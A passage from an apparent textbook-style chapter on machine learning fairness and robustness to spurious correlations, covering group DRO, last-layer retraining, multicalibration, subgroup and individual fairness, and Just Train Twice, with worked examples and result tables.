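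Ordinary training pays little attention to the 56 waterbirds on land because they make up about 1% of the average. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method that Li and colleagues tested on images of cars, minimises the average loss of the worst group instead:

minimise over θ: max over g of (average loss in group g)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. A model with a low worst-group loss also has a low loss on any mixture of the same groups. The method therefore protects against waterbirds on land becoming common, but not against a new kind of background.

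Picking out the worst group at every step makes training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues keep a weight q for each group and adjust it gradually:

1. Start with equal weights.
2. Draw a group at random, then an example from that group, and calculate the example's loss ℓ.
3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × ℓ), where η is a small step size, and divide all the weights by their sum so that they again add up to 1.
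4. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on this example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.
5. Repeat from step 2.

With four weights of 0.25 and η = 0.1, a waterbird on land with a loss of 2 would raise its group's weight to about 0.29 and lower the others to about 0.24. Groups with high losses gain weight until the model improves on them. Sagawa and colleagues prove that the procedure approaches the best solution when the loss is convex, meaning that every local minimum is also a global minimum. The proof does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex.

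At first, the method often failed. Large networks can fit every training image, including the 56 exceptions. When they do, the training loss is close to zero in every group, so group DRO has little left to reduce. With standard settings on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, ordinary training and group DRO both reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% in recognising blond hair. Sagawa and colleagues then used a much stronger penalty on large parameters, which stopped the networks from memorising the images. Group DRO rose to 86.7%, while ordinary training fell to 37.8%, because a network that cannot fit every image must misclassify some, and under ordinary training those errors fall in the smallest group.

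The difference between training and test data also hurts small groups more. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant they tune. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

They also tuned group DRO and a simpler method, drawing examples from every group equally often, and compared the two. In the third data set, MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction.

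| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points. Equal sampling did almost as well as group DRO on the photographs but worse than ordinary training on the sentences, apparently because it gave one rare group too much weight and others too little.

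### Retraining the last layer

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but a later method, described by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, needs them only for a small set. To find out what a network learns when it relies on the background, the researchers first trained one on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images, but rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its final layer gave too much weight to the background.

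They therefore replace only that layer:

1. Train a network on all the data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into a decision.
3. Take a small labelled set with recorded groups, keep every example from the smallest group, and draw the same number from each of the others.
4. Fit a new final layer to this balanced set, with a penalty that encourages it to ignore irrelevant features.
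5. Repeat with ten random draws and average the results.

On the standard Waterbirds data, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, and average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The initial 74.9% is higher than Sagawa and colleagues' 63.7% because the training settings differed. For classifying blond hair in CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

The result weakens the case against supervision in one respect. When the training data had no counterexamples, correct labels left the wrong rule in place, as premise 3 predicts, but a small balanced set was enough to correct the network. In these tests, designers needed far fewer disambiguating examples than the size of the training set would suggest.

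The correction works only if the network has learned the intended features. These networks had already trained on ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images that combined a handwritten digit with a more complicated picture, and they could usually recover the information about the picture. But when the digit predicted the label perfectly and the pictures were photographs of cars and trucks, they could not classify the vehicles with high accuracy from the network's features, because the digit was so much easier to learn.

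### Choosing the wrong groups

In Waterbirds, the designers record the attribute that the model misuses. In practice, they may know only which group the model performs worse for. For example, a model for diagnosing chest X-rays performed better for one sex than the other, and balancing the data between men and women did not help. Men and women differed in how often their X-rays showed chest drains and electrode wires, which the model used as signs of disease. When researchers balanced the test data for these objects, the difference in performance between the sexes disappeared.

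Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, created this situation in four data sets of images and text. In the training data, a misleading attribute, such as a pacemaker in an X-ray, matched the label for 95% of the examples in one group and 80% in the other, but it did not help predict the label in the test data. Ordinary training produced a gap in accuracy between the two groups. A designer would naturally try to close that gap by using those groups.

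The researchers then applied equal sampling and group DRO with many definitions of the groups. The table shows accuracy for the two original groups, averaged over data sets and both methods:

| Groups that the method used | Accuracy in the worse-off group | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| The two groups with the gap | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
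| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Misleading attribute and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Misleading attribute, label and the two groups | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Training with the groups that showed the gap worked no better than training with random groups. The differences between the first three rows are smaller than the variation between training runs, so the table alone does not show that using the wrong groups does harm. In a larger set of experiments that included two other methods, grouping by the disadvantaged group reduced overall performance in 10 of 16 cases.

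Giving the two groups equal weight could not help much because they were already equally large. The misleading attribute matched the label in 87.5% of all examples, and equal group weights leave that figure unchanged. Giving equal weight to the four combinations of attribute and label reduces it to 50%, so the attribute no longer predicts the label.

Reweighting the training data brings back part of premise 4, because designers have to know which attribute the model relies on, which in the X-ray case was a tube. Designers who enforce equal acceptance rates for men and women need to know only people's sex, because that condition concerns the decisions themselves. Alloula and colleagues found that splitting groups more finely than necessary made no significant difference, so designers who are unsure which attribute matters can include several candidates.

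### How the methods compare with ordinary training

Most studies compare a new method with ordinary training that received little tuning. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) corrected for this in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*. They tuned every method, including ordinary training, separately on seven image data sets, six of which record a demographic attribute such as sex, race or age. They looked for methods that reduced the performance gap between two groups without lowering performance for either.

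Most methods did not reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training. Group DRO improved results for both groups on one of the seven data sets and worsened them for both on five. Last-layer retraining improved results for both groups on two data sets and worsened them for both on three. Two methods that penalise differences between groups did well on measures such as equalized odds but often reduced accuracy. Choices unrelated to fairness, such as the optimiser and whether the network was pretrained, also changed the gaps between groups considerably.

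Tan and colleagues recommend RandAugment, which applies random changes such as rotations and colour shifts to the training images and uses no group labels. Accuracy for the worse-off group rose on six of seven data sets and stayed the same on the other. But the accuracy gap between the groups widened on five of the seven, because the better-off group gained more. Tan and colleagues nonetheless describe the results as a consistent gain in parity.

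They also advise caution about Waterbirds, because many methods improved both accuracy and fairness on it but had much less success on data about people. They suggest that a link between birds and backgrounds may be easier to break than the subtler and more persistent differences between social groups. The large gains on Waterbirds are therefore weak evidence that the same methods would prevent discrimination in hiring or lending. Their worst-group figures for Waterbirds are also not comparable with those of Sagawa and colleagues, because they compare only the two backgrounds, while Sagawa and colleagues compare four groups.

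### Missing and mistaken group labels

All of these methods except RandAugment need group labels, and organisations often have none. Some organisations infer the labels, as US lenders and regulators have done by estimating borrowers' race from surnames and addresses.

Errors in such guesses can make a measured gap too small or too large. In the hiring example, an auditor without group records might assign every northerner to group A and every southerner to group B, which is right for 80% of people. The auditor would then measure a gap of 18 percentage points in the employer's past decisions instead of the true 30, because the guesses are unrelated to the decisions within each group. For the district model, the auditor would measure a gap of 100 points instead of the true 60, because the model and the auditor both use the district.

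Training is more tolerant of random mistakes. When Alloula and colleagues corrupted the labels for the misleading attribute, performance declined noticeably only after more than 10% were wrong. Even with half the labels corrupted, accuracy in the worse-off group averaged 74.1%, compared with 70.5% for ordinary training. Real mistakes are rarely so random. For example, people whose ethnicity is misclassified from their surnames may differ from the rest of their group.

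Group DRO can also help when the groups are defined by a related attribute instead of the right one. In a further test on blond hair, Sagawa and colleagues replaced each person's recorded sex with whether they wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, such as smiling. This increased the number of groups from four to 64. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when it used recorded sex and 37.8% for ordinary training. It kept most of its benefit, but the researchers chose lipstick because they knew that sex was the problem.

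In *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information*, Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2026) propose a way to choose stand-ins for protected attributes without using the protected attributes themselves. They take a model trained to predict one facial attribute, such as whether a person is smiling, and compare its accuracy between groups defined by other non-protected attributes. They select the attribute with the largest difference in accuracy, then add others with large differences that pass a statistical test of independence from those already selected. Combining n such attributes with the label gives 2^(n+1) classes, and a new loss function trains the network to separate them. Majumdar and colleagues report less bias by sex and age in two collections of photographs. But the method can reduce that bias only if the selected attributes correlate with the protected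 ones, which designers cannot check without the protected attributes. A large difference in accuracy may not be a reliable guide, since it did not identify the right groups in Alloula and colleagues' results.

### When developers may use sensitive data

Group labels may also be missing because the law restricts them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so developers can often use them under the ordinary rules for personal data.

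Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit, process special categories of data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They have to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why they needed the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, so developers who rely on it should check the Act's current text.

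In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders from asking applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. For loans to buy or refinance a main home, however, it requires lenders to ask for some of this information so that regulators can monitor lending. Lenders may also collect it for a "self-test" of whether they comply with the law. But they may not consider race or sex when they evaluate an applicant, which rules out the separate cut-offs that equalized odds and equal opportunity usually need. A mortgage lender may therefore have the records to measure racial discrimination but be barred from using the most direct method of removing it.

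## Protecting groups that nobody has listed

An organisation with the right records can compare its decisions between men and women or between ethnic groups, but this protects only the groups it compares. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an example of what can happen to other groups. A model accepts black men and white women and rejects everyone else, so it accepts people who have exactly one of two attributes, being black and being a woman. With 250 people in each combination, the results are:

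| | Men | Women | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% accepted | 0% accepted | 50% |
| White | 0% accepted | 100% accepted | 50% |
| Overall | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A model can satisfy demographic parity for race and for sex while rejecting every black woman and every white man. If half the people in each combination of race and sex are qualified, such a model also satisfies equalized odds for both attributes.

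Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Fairness gerrymandering can be unintentional. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarises 2019 experiments in which common fairness methods, including reweighting and adjusting a trained model, often satisfied the condition for each listed group but left substantial violations for intersections of those groups.

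Designers could add the intersections to their list. This is easy with two attributes, but 18 yes-or-no attributes have 262,144 full combinations. Designers also cannot demand equal treatment for every possible group. One such group is exactly the people the model misclassifies, and its error rate is always 100%, so only a perfect model would pass. Designers therefore need a way to specify which groups to protect without listing them. Researchers have proposed that designers specify a minimum group size, a class of simple descriptions, a second model that searches for errors, or a measure of how similar two people are.

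### A minimum group size

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, consider services such as speech recognition, where the company does not know which users have a minority accent. It therefore cannot use group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst recorded group. Their method asks for only one number, α, which is the smallest share of the population that a group can have. It considers every reweighting of the examples within a range wide enough to include any group of that size, and minimises the worst average loss among them. This leads to the following objective:

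minimise over θ and η: C × √(average of max(ℓ − η, 0)²) + η

Here θ and ℓ are the parameters and the loss, as before, η is a threshold, and C = √(2(1/α − 1)² + 1). The designers train a model with a fixed threshold, then search for the threshold that gives the lowest total. Examples with a loss below η have no influence on the model. Above η, an example's influence grows with its loss. In one simulation with α = 0.2, the threshold was 0.95, which gives these weights:

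| Probability the model gives the recorded label | Loss | Weight in ordinary training | Weight with η = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 1 | 0 |
| 25% | 1.39 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 5% | 3.00 | 1 | 2.05 |

Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the quantity they minimise is never lower than the average loss of any group with a share of at least α. If this quantity is low, every such group therefore has a low average loss, including groups nobody has thought of.

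The guarantee can be very weak. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. If the designers know only that each group has at least 200 members, all the errors could fall in one group of 200, giving it an error rate of 50%. If a group can have as few as 100 members, its error rate could be 100%. The method's own bound is even looser. With a loss of 1 for each error and 0 for each correct decision, it already allows an error rate of 100% for a group of 200 (α = 0.2). The bound is much tighter when everyone in a group has a similar loss, because a high loss then identifies the group.

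### What happens when users leave

The researchers were especially interested in systems that companies retrain on data from their remaining users. In their simulation, each of two groups gains 1,000 new users every round and loses a fraction of its users equal to its error rate. A group with a constant error rate e eventually settles at 1,000/e users, which is 50,000 at an error rate of 2% and 2,000 at 50%. Ordinary training then gives more weight to the larger group, so predictions for the smaller group get worse and more of its users leave.

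The two groups started at the same size, and a single rule could serve both well. Ordinary training produced such a rule at first, but random fluctuations soon made one group slightly smaller. In most runs, that group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. With the new objective, accuracy stayed at about 80%. Even when the smaller group made up 1% of users, its accuracy was 75%.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method on software that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained it on tweets in African American English and standard English, then paid people to retype tweets in one dialect or the other and asked whether they would keep using the software. They used 1,000 responses to simulate how the number of users would change over time. The method raised median satisfaction for African American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of users who would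 stay from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for standard English. Participants retyped tweets they were given, so the test may not reflect how speakers of the dialect would respond to the software in their own writing.

The main objection is that wrong labels also cause high losses. If 5% of 1,000 labels are wrong at random, the predictions of a model that follows the intended rule will differ from 50 of them. A group of 100 people with a true error rate of 20% adds only 20 errors. The method cannot distinguish the two kinds of error, so most of the extra weight may go to the wrong labels. Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can both protect unknown groups and resist such noise. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern that the "worst-off group" in a classification task may consist mostly of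 misclassified cases rather than a disadvantaged community.

Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions. The people it treats as a minority may not be those who have historically faced discrimination.

### Groups with a simple description

Randomly mislabelled people usually share nothing that a short description could capture, so Kearns and colleagues count only groups that a function from a chosen class can pick out. The designers supply the class of functions and a set of recorded protected attributes. The functions might pick out every combination of yes-or-no attributes, or every group of people whose weighted sum of attributes exceeds some cut-off.

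A model satisfies subgroup fairness for acceptance rates if every group g in the class meets the condition

(share of the population in g) × |acceptance rate in g − overall acceptance rate| ≤ γ

where γ is the tolerance that the designers choose. In the opening example, the left side is zero for men, women, black people and white people. For black women it is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so any tolerance below that exposes the problem. A similar condition compares false positive rates.

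Multiplying by the group's share keeps chance results in tiny groups from causing the test to fail, but it also weakens those groups' protection. With γ = 0.02, the acceptance rate of a group that makes up 10% of the population can differ from the overall rate by up to 20 percentage points. A model could reject everyone in a group that makes up 2% and still pass.

When groups are combinations of yes-or-no attributes, the amount of data an auditor needs for this test grows roughly in proportion to the number of attributes, even though the number of groups doubles with each added attribute. Computation is the harder problem, because an auditor cannot check billions of groups one by one.

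### Why auditing is as hard as learning

Kearns and colleagues show that an auditor can use supervised learning to search for an unfairly treated group, by learning to predict the model's decisions from people's protected attributes. If the decisions differ for some group in the class of groups being audited, membership of that group helps to predict them.

In the opening example, someone who knows only a person's race, or only their sex, can guess the decision correctly half the time. Predicting "accept" for black men and "reject" for everyone else is right 75% of the time, because it is wrong only about white women. A learning algorithm that finds this rule has also found a group that the model treats differently.

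The researchers prove that the connection holds in both directions, so an efficient auditing method would also give an efficient method for weak agnostic learning. In that problem, an algorithm has to do better than chance whenever some rule in the class does, even if no rule fits the data perfectly. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient algorithm can always solve this problem, even for simple combinations of attributes.

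This hardness result, like those for finding stable features, concerns the worst case, and ordinary learning algorithms often succeed on real data. An auditor can therefore use regression or a neural network to search for unfairly treated groups. Any group the search finds is evidence of a violation, which others can check by calculating the group's acceptance rate. If the search finds nothing, it may still have missed an unfairly treated group.

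### Training against an auditor

Kearns and colleagues also use the auditor during training. They treat training as a game between a learner, which chooses models, and an auditor, which chooses groups:

1. The learner trains a model to minimise errors.
2. The auditor searches for the group with the largest violation, averaged over all the models so far.
3. If the violation exceeds γ, the auditor adds a penalty for treating that group differently.
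4. The learner trains a new model to minimise errors plus the average of the penalties so far.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4. The final system picks one of the models at random for each decision.

If both players always found their best move, the system would approach the most accurate system that satisfies the condition. A more complicated version, in which the learner adds random noise to its choices, is guaranteed to get close within a reasonable number of rounds. The researchers used the simpler version in their experiment because each round takes less computation.

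They tested it on data about 1,994 US communities, using it to predict which 30% had the most violent crime. The learner used 122 features. The auditor used 18, mostly about race, and could pick out any group defined by a weighted sum of them. After thousands of rounds, they had a range of models. At one end, the error rate was about 12% and the largest violation of the false positive condition was 0.025. At the other, the error rate was about 21% and the auditor found no violation. A model that predicted low crime everywhere would have an error rate of 30%.

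A violation of 0.025 could mean that low-crime communities making up 10% of the data had a false positive rate 25 percentage points above or below the overall rate. Removing such differences nearly doubled the number of errors. The researchers measured errors and violations on the training data, so the experiment does not show how well the protection would carry over to new communities. The auditor also used regression, which may have missed some violations.

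Subgroup fairness can protect combinations of attributes that nobody has listed, but only if the attributes themselves are recorded. If the 18 features had not included race, the auditor could have detected racial differences only through features correlated with race. Hashimoto and colleagues make this objection about speech recognition, where designers may be unable to define attributes that capture the accents they want to protect.

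### Accurate scores for every describable group

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) allows groups to be defined by any function of the available data, not only by protected attributes. It requires accurate scores instead of equal acceptance rates.

A model is calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies. For example, about 70% of the people with a score of 70% should repay their loans. Calibration within a protected group still allows discrimination. A lender could give everyone in a poor community a score equal to the community's average repayment rate. The scores would be calibrated, but people who were sure to repay would get the same low score as people who were not.

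Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated, within a tolerance α, in every large enough group that a function in a chosen class can identify. If one of these functions identifies the community's reliable borrowers, the lender can no longer give them the community's average score.

Suppose that 1,000 borrowers are split equally between north and south and between young and old, with these repayment rates:

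| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 80% | 20% |
| Old | 20% | 80% |

A score of 50% for everyone is calibrated for the young, the old, northerners and southerners, but it is wrong by 30 percentage points for each of the four intersections, such as young northerners. The lender has no reason to change the scores unless the class includes these intersections.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues correct the scores in a loop. A simpler version, which checks only each group's average, works like this:

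1. Give everyone a score of 50%.
2. For each group in the class, compare the average score with the observed rate of good outcomes.
3. If they differ by more than α, shift the score of everyone in the group by the difference, keeping all scores between 0 and 100%.
4. Stop when no group needs a correction.

In the example, the loop raises the scores of young northerners and old southerners to 80% and lowers the others to 20%. Full multicalibration also divides each group into score bands and makes the same comparison within each one.

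The groups overlap, so correcting one can make another worse, and it may seem that the loop could run forever. It stops because each correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities overall. If the loop shifts a group of S people by an amount Δ, and the observed rate is exact, the sum of squared errors falls by at least S × Δ². For N people, this sum is at most N/4 at the start, since no score of 50% can be wrong by more than one half. If every group contains at least a share γ of the population, each correction reduces the sum by more than γN × α². The loop can therefore make at most

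1 / (4γα²)

corrections. For γ = 10% and α = 5%, the limit is 1,000, however many groups the class contains. In the example, the sum starts at 90 and each of the four corrections reduces it by 22.5.

In practice, designers have only a sample of outcomes. Each correction changes which comparisons the loop makes next, so the loop could begin to fit chance patterns in the sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this with a technique from differential privacy, the study of how to publish statistics without revealing much about any one person. In the worst case, finding the groups that need correcting is as hard as weak agnostic learning, for much the same reason that auditing is.

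### What multicalibration leaves in place

Unlike subgroup fairness, multicalibration barely reduces accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that designers can correct any model to make it multicalibrated while raising its average squared error by less than 6α. A correction that changes the scores a lot makes them more accurate.

Multicalibration avoids a conflict with accuracy because it allows groups to have different rates of the predicted outcome. The researchers give the example of Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A genetic test with equal error rates for both populations might have to distort the risk for one of them. Multicalibration instead requires the test to predict risk accurately within each population.

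For the same reason, the method preserves any label bias. In the hiring example, if the class includes both groups, a multicalibrated model must give them average scores close to the recorded 60% and 30%, whether or not the managers judged the applicants fairly. The district model would fail this test, and correcting it would widen the gap between the groups' average scores from about 11 percentage points to 30. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues aim to prevent discrimination that arises while a model learns from data, and they regard unfair data as the most important problem their method leaves unsolved.

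### A second model that searches for errors

The class of groups can also limit a method that gives extra weight to errors. Lahoti and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, train two models against each other. A learner makes the predictions, and an adversary assigns a weight to each training example based on its features and label. The objective is

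minimise over the learner, maximise over the adversary: average of (weight × loss)

The weights have a fixed total, so the adversary can raise the average loss only by moving weight to examples with high losses. The learner then improves on those examples, the adversary moves weight to others that now have high losses, and the two steps repeat.

Designers supply no group labels or minimum group size, but they choose the adversary's inputs and how complex its weighting rule can be. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* that this restricts the search to "computationally identifiable" groups, the idea behind multicalibration.

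The restriction helps with random noise. In the earlier case of 100 errors among 1,000 people, Hashimoto and colleagues' method can move all the weight to the 100 errors. A simple adversary cannot do this if the errors are spread evenly, because no rule it can use separates them from the correct decisions. If 60 of the errors are in one district of 200 people, the adversary can give more weight to everyone there, including the 140 people whom the learner classified correctly. However, a very simple adversary may be unable to describe the disadvantaged group, while a very complicated one can memorise individual wrong labels.

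Restricting the adversary does not help if the wrong labels are concentrated in one group. In Blum and Stangl's example, managers recorded half of group B's good workers as bad, and rejecting everyone in group B already fits that group's labels better than the right rule does. The right rule contradicts 30% of the labels in group B and 10% in group A, so an adversary that can identify group B would give it more weight. That would reward the learner even more for rejecting the whole group.

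In *Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing*, Ni, Han and colleagues (2024) suspect that biased labels have a similar effect in COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether offenders will commit another crime. They trained a simple model without race and compared its error rates for two racial groups. The largest gap was 13 percentage points where the model was less than 60% confident, but gaps reached 35 to 37 points where it was more than 80% confident. They interpret this as a sign that the model learned the bias in the labels along with the easier patterns. The growth in COMPAS alone does not prove that biased labels were the cause, because they had no correct labels to compare with and some gaps also grew with confidence in a second data set, about income.

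### Equal losses for everyone

Wang, Li and colleagues tried to avoid any assumption about groups. They reasoned that a model with the same loss on every example must have the same average loss for every group, however anyone divides the population. Their method reduces the variation in losses between examples as far as it can without raising the average loss. They proved that the largest gap in average loss between groups is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the losses.

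A model could make all its losses equal by predicting equally badly for everyone. If it predicted 0.5 for every yes-or-no outcome, each squared error would be 0.25. The researchers prevent this by prioritizing the average loss. When reducing the variation in losses would increase the average, they adjust the training step so that the average still falls.

The method substantially improved fairness when the task was to predict a number, but usually not when it was to choose between categories. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how accuracy is measured, with each decision counted as either right or wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 55% for one applicant and 95% for another. Bringing these probabilities closer together makes the losses more equal but leaves accuracy unchanged, because both decisions were already right. The result is discouraging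 for hiring and lending, where the outcome is usually a yes or a no.

### Similar people, similar decisions

Designers can also dispense with groups and compare individuals. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, propose that a model should treat any two people similarly if they are similar with respect to the task. The designers supply a distance d between people, from 0 for two people who are the same in every relevant way to 1 for two who are completely different. If f(x) is the probability that the model accepts person x, the condition for a yes-or-no decision is

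|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′)

for every pair of people. Two applicants at a distance of 0.1, for example, can have chances of acceptance that differ by at most 10 percentage points. Because a sharp cut-off separates nearly identical people, the model has to make some decisions at random.

This condition excludes the rule at the start of the section. If race and sex do not affect the distance, a black woman and a black man with the same qualifications are at distance 0 and must have the same chance. The condition also excludes proxies that nobody has identified. If the distance depends only on a skills test, no combination of district, vocabulary and browsing history can give two applicants with the same test result different chances.

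Individual fairness sometimes implies similar treatment of groups. Suppose an auditor can pair each member of group A with a member of an equally large group B so that the average distance within pairs is 0.05. The groups' acceptance rates can then differ by at most 5 percentage points. If the groups are far apart by the chosen measure, individual fairness permits a large gap. Dwork and colleagues describe separate techniques for enforcing demographic parity in that case.

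The difficulty is choosing the distance. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) points out that the people who set the policy have to define it, and that people who count as similar for one purpose may not for another. In the hiring example, the district model satisfies the condition if living in different districts puts two applicants at distance 1, but violates it if district does not count. Designers can leave district out without knowing that it is a proxy, but they do need to know everything that should count and how much.

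That is close to knowing the intended rule. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest that in many applications, a natural distance between two people is the difference between their true probabilities of a good outcome. But a designer who knew those probabilities would not need to train a model. Individual fairness therefore requires designers to describe the pattern they want instead of listing the ones they don't, which is often no easier. In their 2025 survey, Wang, Yin and colleagues still list the choice of distance as a challenge that often requires expert knowledge. They also warn that applying the condition uniformly can restrict predictions more for some groups than for others, which may increase the disparities between them.

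### Learning similarity from human judgements

People may be able to recognise similar applicants even if they cannot write a formula for similarity. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions a proposal by Ilvento to obtain the similarity measure with help from a human arbiter. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, suggest that a panel of experts could score a small sample of pairs for similarity.

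A sample is necessary because there are so many pairs. A pool of 1,000 applicants contains 499,500 pairs, and a panel that judged 500 would cover about 0.1% of them. Kim and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee the original condition from such a sample, because the distance between two people whom nobody compared could be almost anything. They use a weaker condition, which limits the average difference in treatment over each large set of pairs that a class of simple functions can pick out. One such set could be all pairs of a man and a woman with the same test result. The model might still treat the two people in one pair very differently, as long as the average for the set stayed within the limit.

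The experts' scores are also a kind of label and can have the same faults. A panel of the managers who turned away suitable people from group B might judge a strong applicant from that group to be unlike an equally strong applicant from group A. A model could then reject the first and accept the second without breaking the condition.

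## Inferring hidden groups from a model's mistakes

A model that relies on an unwanted correlation makes mistakes on the examples that contradict it. A hiring model that relies on district, for instance, rejects suitable applicants from the south and accepts unsuitable ones from the north. Several methods use such mistakes as a substitute for group labels. They train a helper model in the ordinary way, treat the examples it gets wrong as likely counterexamples, and give those examples more weight when they train the final model. Designers do not have to name a pattern, a group or a class of groups, but they must assume that the helper's mistakes come mostly from the unwanted correlation.

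### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, describe the simplest version, known as JTT:

1. Train a helper model by ordinary training, but stop early.
2. Collect every training example that the helper misclassifies. These examples form the error set.
3. Copy the examples in the error set so that each appears λ times. All other examples appear once.
4. Train the final model on the enlarged data by ordinary training.

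The helper's training has to stop early because a large network eventually fits every training example, which would leave the error set empty. JTT therefore assumes that, when training stops, the helper has learned the unwanted correlation but not yet the intended rule.

Suppose an employer has correct labels for 1,000 past applicants, half of them suitable. The district matches the label for 950 of them: 475 suitable northerners and 475 unsuitable southerners. The other 50 are 25 suitable southerners and 25 unsuitable northerners. Work history shows who is suitable, but it is harder to learn than the district, so the helper follows the district and misclassifies exactly those 50 people. The effect of copying them depends on λ:

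| λ | Examples the district gets right | Examples the district gets wrong | Accuracy of the district |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 50 | 95% |
| 5 | 950 | 250 | 79% |
| 19 | 950 | 950 | 50% |
| 50 | 950 | 2,500 | 28% |

At λ = 19 the district predicts nothing, so the final model can improve only by learning from work history. At λ = 50 the district is misleading in the opposite direction, and a model could gain accuracy by favouring southerners. The best λ depends on how many counterexamples the data contain, which designers usually do not know.

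Liu and colleagues tested JTT on the bird, celebrity and sentence data described earlier, and on CivilComments, online comments that a model must classify as toxic or harmless. Mentions of groups such as women or Muslims correlate with toxicity there, so ordinary models often classify harmless comments about them as toxic.

| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO, with group labels |
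|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. JTT's result on CivilComments is less impressive than it looks, because simply balancing toxic and harmless comments did about as well as group DRO.

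The error sets included many examples from outside the worst-performing groups. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the group that ordinary training handles worst, but they made up only 19% of the set. More than half of the set was waterbirds on water, whose background matches their label. Liu and colleagues suspect that the helper model misclassified these birds because waterbirds are rare in the training data. When the researchers removed waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%, so part of JTT's benefit came from compensating for the shortage of waterbirds. Replacing each image in the original error set with a random one from the same group barely changed worst-group accuracy (86.0%), so the benefit depends on the mix of groups rather than the particular images.

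JTT's performance also depends on fixing the error set once. A related method that continually recalculates which examples have the highest losses reached only 75.9% on Waterbirds. Updating JTT's error set every ten passes through the data lowered its worst-group accuracy to 77.1%.

### Other ways to find the groups

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train the helper and the final model at the same time. They also exaggerate the helper's reliance on easy patterns by giving it an unusual loss:

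(1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the probability that the helper gives to the recorded label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, this multiplies each example's influence by p^q. With q = 0.7, the factor is 0.93 for an example with p = 90% and 0.20 for one with p = 10%, so the helper learns mainly from examples it already gets right. The final model then gives each example the weight

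helper's loss / (helper's loss + final model's loss)

Suppose the final model still gives every label a probability of 50%. If the helper gives a counterexample's label a probability of 5%, the counterexample gets a weight of 0.81. A typical example whose label gets 95% from the helper has a weight of 0.07. In Liu and colleagues' tests, this method did better than ordinary training but worse than JTT on all four data sets.

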